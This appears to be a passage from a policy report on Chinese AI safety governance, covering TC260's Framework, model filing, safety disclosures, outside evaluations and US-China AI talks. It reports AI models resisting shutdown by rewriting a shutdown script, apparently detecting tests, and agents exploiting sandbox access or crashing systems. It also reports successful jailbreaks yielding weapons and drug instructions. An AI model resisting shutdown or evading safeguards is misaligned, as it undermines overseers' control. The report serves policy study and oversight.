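The company assesses the service itself or hires another organisation to do it. The company then sends the assessment report to the CAC's office in its province, with supporting material such as its keyword list and test questions. Officials there examine the documents and test the model before the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. A company that connects its app to a model someone else has already filed goes through a shorter registration with the local office.

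TC260 told providers in its February 2024 technical document, TC260-003, to assess their services against the document's ninth chapter when they file, and to submit the report. Providers state whether the service meets each requirement. The document's successor, GB/T 45654-2025, now supports the same procedure, though Wen Yuheng suggested that officials may also have the Framework in mind.

Companies file in large numbers. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 records of generative AI models from the registry, updated to November 2025. But the registry provides little information about what happens after filing. It lists model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 share one entry, and later versions mostly don't appear. It also excludes companies' internal systems and unreleased research. A model can therefore become much more capable without any change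 to the public record, although the CAC may learn about it privately.

### What developers publish about severe risks

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a specific published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine had such a result at or before launch. None of the companies had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

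The counting method makes the percentage look low. The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that the researchers did not count a flagship model's result for its other sizes and versions. A developer that tested one large model thoroughly and released twenty smaller ones would score under 5 percent. SemiAnalysis also warned that developers may have run tests without publishing the results, and it gave no comparable figures for American developers. The counting method explains less of the shortage of results at launch, when customers were deciding whether to use the models.

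Companies that disclosed little may still have followed the Framework. In its 2024 guidelines, TC260 called for developers to write a detailed report after testing, and an unpublished report would satisfy that.

Companies also describe their safety work in general terms, but SemiAnalysis did not count these descriptions. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek says that throughout development it conducts safety assessments and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. DeepSeek also advises people who use agents to restrict the agents' permissions and require human approval for significant operations. This is close to TC260's advice on agents, but it is also ordinary security practice. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers, noted that Z.ai had begun to share more about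 how it assesses risks, but they still found disclosures by Z.ai and other companies inadequate.

Regulators may know much more than the public. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that a 2025 rule requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but does not require them to tell anyone else. He also looked for incidents in the developers' technical papers. Some described agents that exploited network access their sandboxes already allowed, or crashed internal systems. None described an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing an incident in someone else's systems.

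### Tests by outsiders

In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time against advanced prompt attacks.

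These are poor results on a risk TC260 had named in 2024, but CAICT cannot order a developer to withdraw a model. Companies are invited to register for its next round of tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so those most worried about their results can stay away. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have also started building a benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes did not appear to be set up for testing frontier models when Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) examined it in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*.

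Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, publishes the most regular measurements. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform uses benchmarks and red-teaming to give models a risk index in four areas. An early summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reported that the highest recorded index had risen over a year by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The index stayed low for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, while for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax it rose early and then fell in some areas.

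The 2026 results are more worrying. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In August, Concordia announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain part of the increase.

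Concordia AI's most detailed public test of a Chinese model is its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, but could not change or veto the findings. The testers used the model through its API and compared it with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. They covered cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, the range of risks that SemiAnalysis had found missing two months earlier.

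DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open and closed models in every area, and it was substantially safer than its predecessor. Concordia AI stresses that weaker capabilities do not necessarily mean a lower risk in use. The model avoided persuasion on harmful topics much more than its predecessor but clearly less than the other models. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In shutdown tests, it rewrote the script meant to stop it in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when the attackers adapted to its defences.

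Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown figures because the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested. The results came out more than three months after 13 August, the date in the model's name. That was too late to inform most customers' first decision to use the model, though the results could still inform the next release.

### Delayed releases and limits on cyber misuse

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 when it announced the model in August 2026. Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* reports a planned delay of up to two weeks. A Concordia researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's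 work and had trained it to refuse malicious tasks.

Screening and monitoring protect a model only while Z.ai or another careful provider runs it. When people download the weights and run the model themselves, its trained refusals are the only safeguard left. Two weeks would give defenders a short head start but would not change who could eventually get the model.

Z.ai also published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 found. Colville reports that the list later disappeared from the company's website and that Z.ai now says it will publish findings through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules restrict how companies disclose vulnerabilities, so even a company that wants to be open may have to use official channels.

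Other developers became more careful in the autumn. Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. In October, Concordia AI noted that Kimi had curbs on cyber offence and that ByteDance had a new safety department.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model now needs separate approvals for online service and open-weight release. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. The comparison makes sense, because releasing a model adds little danger if people can already download a better one. But it also lets the acceptable level of risk rise whenever a competitor releases a more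 dangerous model.

### Two voluntary texts beside the Framework

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the safety commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body closely tied to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier safety. Ten of the signatories also helped draft standards, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).

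These terms resemble the promises Western developers made at international summits, and neither carries a penalty. There is no known public audit of which companies have kept these terms. The SemiAnalysis count can't serve as one because it includes releases from years before anyone signed. An audit could start by checking, for example, whether each signatory has a safety team and what that team can stop.

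The other text is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia first published in 2025 and have since revised as version 2.0. It is much narrower than TC260's Framework and more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. It covers severe risks such as cyber offence, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. A developer whose model crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, should strengthen its safeguards and limit deployment. If the model crosses a "red line", which marks intolerable risk, the developer should suspend development or deployment. When the laboratory's researchers tested frontier models against the first version, none crossed a red line.

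DeepSeek's December policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework. This is the clearest case in this report of a Chinese developer adopting voluntary guidance on severe risks, and the guidance came from a laboratory and a consultancy. However, Concordia helped write the framework and monitors models' risks, and DeepSeek commissioned it to test one of those models. Concordia has been open about these roles, but a second evaluator would make the results easier to trust. Funding for one may be hard to find, as ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes independent safety work in China as having "basically no money".

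Academic research is growing faster. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Concordia released its annual survey of the field, *State of AI Safety in China*, in July. More papers give developers better methods, but the groups writing them are mostly at universities and do not decide when a company releases a model.

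### Why a company would act on advice

One reason for companies to act early is that rules may be coming. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, which drew on Reuters reporting. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts warned in July that a change in the regulation of open models might be imminent. The mandatory standard on agents is also forthcoming. A developer that already has an approval process for releases will find new rules easier to meet, and may persuade officials that strict ones are unnecessary.

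Developers also share an interest in preventing a disaster, because one careless company could cause restrictions for all of them. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, says a major security incident is the one thing that could reverse Beijing's support for open releases.

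Commercial reputation probably matters too, particularly abroad. DeepSeek paid for an evaluation that it could not veto, and published its own policy a week after the results. A company that wanted only to satisfy Chinese officials could have shown them the results privately. Both documents use the term "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act also uses for its binding duties on the most capable general-purpose models. DeepSeek may therefore have been preparing for European regulators or customers as much as Chinese ones.

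Neither explanation accounts for the large difference between the treatment of unlawful content and that of severe risks. Thousands of services have gone through filing, where assessors use detailed tests for political and other unlawful content, while public results on severe risks are rare. SemiAnalysis concluded that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess or publish risks according to a model's capabilities. CAICT has observed that Chinese evaluations focus more than foreign ones on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. It ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

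A filed product can therefore be strict about politics and weak against other kinds of misuse. In Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the China Media Project describes using simple English-language jailbreaks to get accurate instructions for fentanyl, anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max gave similar answers. Jailbreaks also work on American models, and DeepSeek's protections have since improved. But these failures are unsurprising when a company must pass a test on political content and can choose whether to test for other misuse.

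Enforcement explains most of what companies do. Expectations of future rules and concern about reputation better explain the exceptions, which involve a few leading companies that have foreign users and a lot to lose from new restrictions.

The Framework's own effect is hard to identify from this record. Eleven months after TC260 warned about open models in Framework 2.0, Z.ai delayed releasing its weights. The warning may have contributed, but the July attack on Hugging Face and GLM-5.3's own cyber abilities are at least as likely to have prompted the delay. SemiAnalysis stopped counting one day after Framework 3.0 came out, too early to measure any response. Better evidence would be a rise in disclosure after one edition that other events could not explain, or company records showing that TC260's advice changed a release, but neither is public so far.

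### Models without a public service

The filing system covers services, which leaves a gap when a developer publishes a model's weights and runs no service of its own.

| How people use the model | Who files under the Interim Measures |
|---|---|
| The developer's public chatbot in mainland China | The developer |
| Another company's public app in mainland China | That company, through filing or the shorter registration |
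| A company's internal system | Normally nobody |
| A private download | Nobody |
| A service offered only abroad | Nobody |

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. Most leading developers also run public chatbots, so the CAC has some influence over them. But the CAC reviews the chatbot with its filters on, and a downloaded model may have none. Concordia AI found that guardrails raised DeepSeek's safety scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, but a criminal running the weights on a private server could leave the guardrails out.

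A legitimate company abroad can also build on the weights without any Chinese filing. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched as Japan's largest model, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Rakuten is responsible for its own service, but its users in Japan may be exposed to a hidden flaw in DeepSeek's base model that no assessor in either country looked for.

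Beijing has not decided how to close the gap. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Homeland Security News Wire reports that the standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them.

A binding rule may come first from the trade authorities. In October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with advance registration for some exports. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would prohibit exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of those that discover vulnerabilities. Concordia AI does not expect the controls to end open-weight releases. The controls' effect will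 depend largely on whether the ministries treat posting a model for public download as an export.

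## How the frameworks address foreign governments

In Framework 3.0, TC260 listed other countries' export controls as a risk of AI. About three weeks later, in October 2026, Chinese ministries proposed their own controls on AI exports. The entry does little to help engineers make a model safer. It makes more sense as signalling, which means publishing or citing a document to tell another government what one believes, wants or may do. Such passages take up a small part of the Framework, and most of them repeat phrases that Chinese leaders and diplomats were already using.

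### Passages with foreign readers in view

The English translation is the clearest sign that TC260 wants foreigners to read the Framework. The CAC attached a bilingual version of the second edition to its announcement, according to Geopolitechs. Chinese standards bodies do not translate everything. For example, in June 2026 SAC ordered an English version of only one of 29 planned mandatory standards.

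TC260 also gave Framework 1.0 the international purpose of promoting consensus on AI safety among governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi's diplomatic statement of 2023, lists the same six groups in the same order. TC260 was implementing the Initiative and may have copied its list, so the choice of audience, with governments first, may not have been deliberate.

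TC260 no longer mentions the Initiative in the preface to Framework 3.0, although the CAC still does in its notice. Instead, TC260 writes that it is looking for the right answers to four "questions of the times" about AI, which it does not list. They are probably the four at the start of Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a press release that later quotes a speech Xi gave in July. Those questions are how people should live alongside thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms help make decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how to include everyone as the divide widens. A Chinese official would probably recognise the reference, but many foreign officials would not.

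In its entry on supply chains, TC260 blames technological monopolies and export controls in certain countries for the risk of losing access to chips, software and tools. It has now added services to that 2024 list, which could include foreign cloud computing or AI models. TC260 names no country, but the United States is the obvious one.

TC260 still puts this entry under inherent risks, where it fits badly because another government's trade policy is not a defect in a model. The entry closely matches China's diplomatic position. In July 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposed "technological blockade", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*. In September, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to *Beijing hits back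 at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story in Business Standard. The entry also has a practical use within China, because a company that takes it seriously will look for a second supplier of chips.

TC260 is more ambiguous in its discussion of cyberattacks, where it writes that the uneven development of AI is upsetting the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. A government without advanced models might read this as a comment on American power, but it could equally describe the gap between a large bank and a small company.

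In its opening principles, TC260 calls for active study of "consensus guidelines" on catastrophic risks. This wording is more cautious than an offer to negotiate, though some foreign readers will take it as one. TC260 proposes studying guidelines, not adopting them, and does not define a catastrophe or say whose consensus it means. It is more direct in the fifth principle, where it recommends preventing agents from getting out of control and building an international consensus on governance. A diplomat who wanted to discuss runaway agents with a Chinese counterpart could quote that sentence with some confidence.

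In the fourth principle, on cooperation, TC260 wants countries to make full use of "authoritative, open" platforms such as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China champions WAICO, which 29 countries signed up to found in July, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026*. The principle names no other platform, not even the United Nations, which Chinese diplomats call the main channel for governing AI. PolicyCN's commentary *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents WAICO and American export controls as the centres of two competing approaches to AI. TC260's Framework is a technical document that includes both, so readers who share that view will find it more political than its title suggests.

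TC260, a standards committee, also calls for countries to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Chinese companies would find it easier to sell AI in countries whose standards matched China's.

China's statements on AI also often refer to sovereignty. Under the Initiative, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and no one should use an advantage in AI to interfere in its internal affairs. Ten days after the release of Framework 2.0, a Chinese vice foreign minister told a UN meeting that AI governance should uphold "sovereign equality", according to the foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). Appendix 3 of Framework 3.0, on trustworthy AI, reportedly mentions sovereignty too, but the wording is unconfirmed. If TC260 repeated the Initiative's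 clause there, it would be advising Chinese developers as well as criticising foreign ones, since Chinese models are now used around the world.

### September 2026 by date

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that this would require China's cooperation, but he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for a slowdown the same weekend. On Sunday the state-run newspaper *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

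TC260 released Framework 3.0 on September 14, 2026. It had released the 2024 and 2025 versions at the same annual September event, so the date was probably not a response to Amodei. The same day, Reuters asked the foreign ministry about the American calls. Guo gave a three-sentence answer, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. He said that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. He did not mention the Framework or discuss any risk of AI.

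Guo may have had nothing public to cite. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), another copy of the Associated Press story, is timestamped 6:03 p.m. Beijing time, and Xinhua posted the CAC's notice on the Framework at 8:02 p.m. But TC260 had presented the document at a public ceremony that day, and the ministry could have asked the CAC about it. The question Guo was asked better explains why he didn't cite the Framework. Reuters had asked about the calls to slow down and the danger to America of a Chinese lead, and he replied by criticising confrontation.

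On September 15, Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify that answer and to say how China assessed the risks of AI, including its use to produce biological weapons. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*, places this exchange after the briefing, and ETV Bharat likewise quotes a statement posted on the ministry's website. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) instead reports that Guo made the remarks at the briefing. The transcript is the better source on the timing, which matters because officials have more time to agree on the wording of an answer sent afterwards.

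Guo's second answer was much milder. He said China had "noted" the American industry's remarks and did not repeat the charge of fear-mongering. He said the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards and prevent AI from "getting out of control". He then described China's efforts to improve its laws, regulations, policies and ethical rules, and cited the release of Framework 3.0 the day before.

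Guo attributed the Framework to "relevant authorities" without naming TC260, and he did not mention that it was voluntary. Because he had just discussed laws and regulations, a listener unfamiliar with the Framework could easily have mistaken it for a law or regulation. He described its contents only as an updated classification of risks with recommended technical and governance measures.

Guo also left the question about biological weapons largely unanswered. In the ministry's English version, he said that China took seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, which are the first and third classes in Framework 3.0. Helping someone to make a weapon would normally belong to the second class, application risks. He did promise to prevent "abuse and misuse" in general, and the translation may have left out application risks, since Xinhua's Russian service reported that he referred to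 risks inherent in AI and risks that arise from its use. He could have given Bloomberg a specific answer from TC260's texts, because the committee has recommended since 2024 that sensitive data on biological weapons be kept out of training.

In the rest of the reply, Guo said that no country or company could solve these problems alone and that China supported the UN as the main channel for global AI governance. He cited the Framework as evidence of what China was doing at home and did not propose that other countries adopt it.

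Guo's citation was reported more widely than most news about technical guidance. Xinhua covered it in English and Russian, and the Turkish news site Haberler published Xinhua's Turkish version. The Chinese embassy in Sierra Leone posted the ministry's transcripts. But the ministry does not seem to have planned a campaign around the document. At the next day's briefing, nobody asked about AI and Guo did not bring up the Framework himself, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 16, 2026*.

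The citation still helped Beijing, partly because of its timing. ETV Bharat reports that on the Monday, President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a scam and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a "strong and smart president". Guo could make China look like the more careful of the two powers by pointing to new safety guidance a day later.

Some similarities between Guo's reply and the Framework come from shared sources. In July, Xi called for developing AI "for the positive and for good" and for a just and equitable system of global governance, according to the foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). TC260 used the first phrase in its preface, and Guo used both. Lin Jian spoke of holding the "bottom line of security" two months before Guo did. Officials across the Chinese government repeat such phrases, so matching words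 do not show that the diplomats and drafters worked together.

### Is the main audience foreign or domestic?

Sheehan and Singer asked whether TC260 wrote Framework 2.0 mainly for foreigners or for Chinese officials and companies. They argued that a text written for foreigners should be read first as diplomacy, while one written for a domestic audience is more likely to show what Chinese experts really think and which rules may follow. They concluded that the audience was primarily domestic. In their view, the Framework lets China lead by example abroad but does not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement.

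Sheehan and Singer's best evidence is the choice of venue. TC260 released Framework 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. At the UN meetings, China instead presented a vague initiative on international cooperation in applying AI. Sheehan and Singer also point to the new standards that followed the first edition, but these are weaker evidence because most of the work on them had begun before that edition appeared. Still, a document that records what Chinese standards bodies are already doing is mainly of interest to people in China.

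Chinese diplomacy in the following weeks supports their view, since diplomats chose Xi's Initiative as the text to present abroad. At a meeting of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in autumn 2025, the Chinese delegation used its statement, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*, to list the country's contributions to AI governance: Xi's Initiative, a UN resolution, a plan for helping developing countries, the proposed WAICO and the new cooperation initiative. The list did not include Framework 2.0, although TC260 had just published a fuller account of how AI could spread knowledge of chemical weapons, a subject directly relevant to the OPCW. In November, China (2025) opened a submission to a UN commission on science and technology by reproducing the text of the Initiative.

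There is also evidence that the Framework is meant partly for foreign audiences. The CAC's announcement of Framework 2.0, as translated by Geopolitechs, included the aims of advancing cooperation under multilateral mechanisms and building a model of governance that crosses borders. China Daily quoted an official of CNCERT-CC, which organised the drafting, making a similar point. In another China Daily article, an expert named Hong, presumably the Beijing professor Hong Yanqing, said the new edition brought China closer to international norms and offered a "China solution" to global AI governance. SESEC, the European standards project, considered even the first edition neutral and adaptable enough for other countries to adopt. It also expected new Chinese standards to follow the Framework, so it saw no conflict between guiding standards in China and being adopted abroad.

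The quotations in *China Daily* are weak evidence that the Framework was meant for foreign readers, because an English-language state newspaper will naturally emphasise what matters to foreigners. The venue does not settle who the intended readers were either. Cybersecurity Week is the CAC's annual event and speeches at the UN are the foreign ministry's job, so TC260 might have released the Framework in Kunming whoever it hoped would read it.

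Framework 3.0 addresses foreign readers somewhat more than earlier versions did. It explicitly discusses an international consensus on loss of control and recommends WAICO by name, and a foreign ministry spokesman cited it within a day. But most of the text is still meant for people in China. The guidelines and the appendix on agents take up about 18 of the 48 pages in the Chinese version, while the principle on international cooperation is one paragraph and the section on deepening consensus about governance is about a page.

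TC260's treatment of open models is another reason to think it was not writing mainly to impress foreigners. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September, Xi proposed an initiative on open-source AI and promised to set up an open-source community for the group's members. On 14 September, TC260 published its warning about weak safeguards in open models. Publicity for China's AI diplomacy would probably have omitted or softened that warning.

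TC260 most likely writes for a domestic audience, and diplomats use the result when it suits them. That was probably already true of Framework 2.0, but the diplomatic use became easy to see in September 2026. Foreign analysts have valued the Framework as a fairly candid guide to official thinking, but its drafters may become more careful about what they admit if they start to expect a spokesman to quote each edition.

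### What would make the message believable

A government's statement is believable when making it requires sacrifices that an insincere government would refuse. By that test, Framework 3.0 is a weak signal. The CAC and its partners spent some months of expert time on it, but it did not require China to delay a model, give up a sale or admit an inspector. TC260 could also delete the passage on catastrophic risks next year, or publish no new edition, without breaking a promise to anyone.

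Nonbinding statements can still be useful when both sides want the same thing. Neither China nor the United States gains from an AI agent that attacks computers at random, so neither has much reason to lie about wanting to prevent it. American officials can learn from the Framework which dangers Chinese experts recognise and what they call them. The Framework is less informative where the two countries' interests conflict, because even a government that plans to race ahead would like its rivals to believe that it will act with restraint.

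Foreign governments therefore need to separate Beijing's message that it takes the extreme risks of AI seriously from its message that it would limit its own AI development if others did the same. Domestic action, such as making developers test for those risks, could support the first message. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because the Communist Party has its own reasons to want AI under control whatever Washington does. The head of the Ministry of State Security, which is not known for an interest in arms control, had also called publicly for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks, according to Business Standard.

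The table lists some later acts that would cost China something and that outsiders could check.

| Possible act | Cost to China | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Require tests for catastrophic risks before a model's release | Chinese developers lose time to American ones | The text of the rule, and any releases it delays |
| Block the release of a leading Chinese model on safety grounds | Lost sales and prestige | Whether the model comes out |
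| Tell other governments promptly about a serious incident involving a Chinese model | Embarrassment and foreign scrutiny | Whether they hear of it from Beijing first |
| Let foreign evaluators test models and publish the results | Less secrecy about weaknesses | The results |
| Agree with other countries on a limit for dangerous capabilities | Less freedom in a race for better AI | Compliance, if the agreement allows inspection |

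The first two would mainly show that Beijing takes the risks seriously. The last three would also be evidence of its willingness to cooperate, because they would expose China to pressure from governments it doesn't trust. The mandatory standard on agents, due around the end of 2027, could count towards the first if it covers loss of control and regulators enforce it. It would require little new effort if it mostly covered the account controls and record-keeping that careful companies already have.

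A policy that hurts Chinese interests can also have more than one explanation. If Beijing restricted the export of powerful open models, Chinese developers would lose foreign users. Officials might be trying to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, or valuable technology from competitors. A foreign government could learn more from the details. A rule that stopped only models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities would suggest a safety motive, while one that covered every advanced model would look more like industrial policy.

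One existing Chinese promise could already be tested. In July 2025, the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, and several partners released, in Chinese and English, AI safety commitments for companies. According to IT Home, these added international cooperation and frontier risks to the commitments companies had signed in December 2024. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice. Publishing each company's results, including failures, would do more to convince foreigners than another edition of the Framework.

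The channel for AI incidents that China and the United States agreed on in late September is a harder test. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested uncontrollable agents as a topic for the two countries' talks. TC260 has recommended an international consensus on the same problem. Agreeing to discuss it requires very little of either side. But if a Chinese company's agent broke into a foreign network, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether to warn the country affected or protect the company and itself from blame.

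TC260 could also take a little more risk with its own signal in the next edition. It could describe a failure by a named Chinese model and explain how the company responded, whereas the box on unexpected behaviour described only unnamed models. The company would probably object, and foreign critics would quote the passage for years.

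## What effect they have had on international talks

The public record of AI talks between China and the United States contains little evidence that the Framework shaped them. The two governments agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents less than two weeks after TC260 released Framework 3.0, but they were already discussing AI before the first edition came out.

### From Geneva to Washington

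The first official US-China meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, four months before Framework 1.0. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the CAC was one of several agencies supporting the Chinese side. The CAC, the regulator behind the Framework, therefore seems to have had some part in the talks from the start.

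The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, writes that the American delegation brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic.

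In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. TC260 had published Framework 1.0 two months earlier, but it warned about people using AI to design weapons, not about AI deciding whether to launch them. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. The governments did not agree on a new dialogue until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

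The US and China described their talks on AI differently. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) is a report on trade that mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end.

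Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced both the dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They mostly match, but the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The White House also wrote "super intelligence" throughout, where the State Council wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on the American term.

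| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| New York, 20 September | A proposed system for reporting incidents that threaten national security | Dialogue on "AI-related issues" during trade talks |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | An AI dialogue and incident channel |
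| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans involved in any military decision that uses AI | Cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The Chinese commerce ministry called the New York meeting the "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier, so the ministry was presumably counting only talks under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. It said follow-up work would also take place under that mechanism. The move to this mechanism put trade and finance officials in charge of a subject that diplomats and security officials had handled in 2024. It also moved the talks further from the CAC, and it is unclear whether anyone from the CAC or TC260 attended in 2026.

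### The November round

The Taiwanese news site UDN reports that the two sides had agreed to hold the next round on 27 November and were working out the agenda and the list of participants. No second source confirms the date, and neither government is known to have announced a result. The two sides may have met in private or postponed the meeting.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But the meeting lasted an hour, and Trump also wanted to raise Iran and farm exports (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in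 Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), which left little time for the details of model testing.

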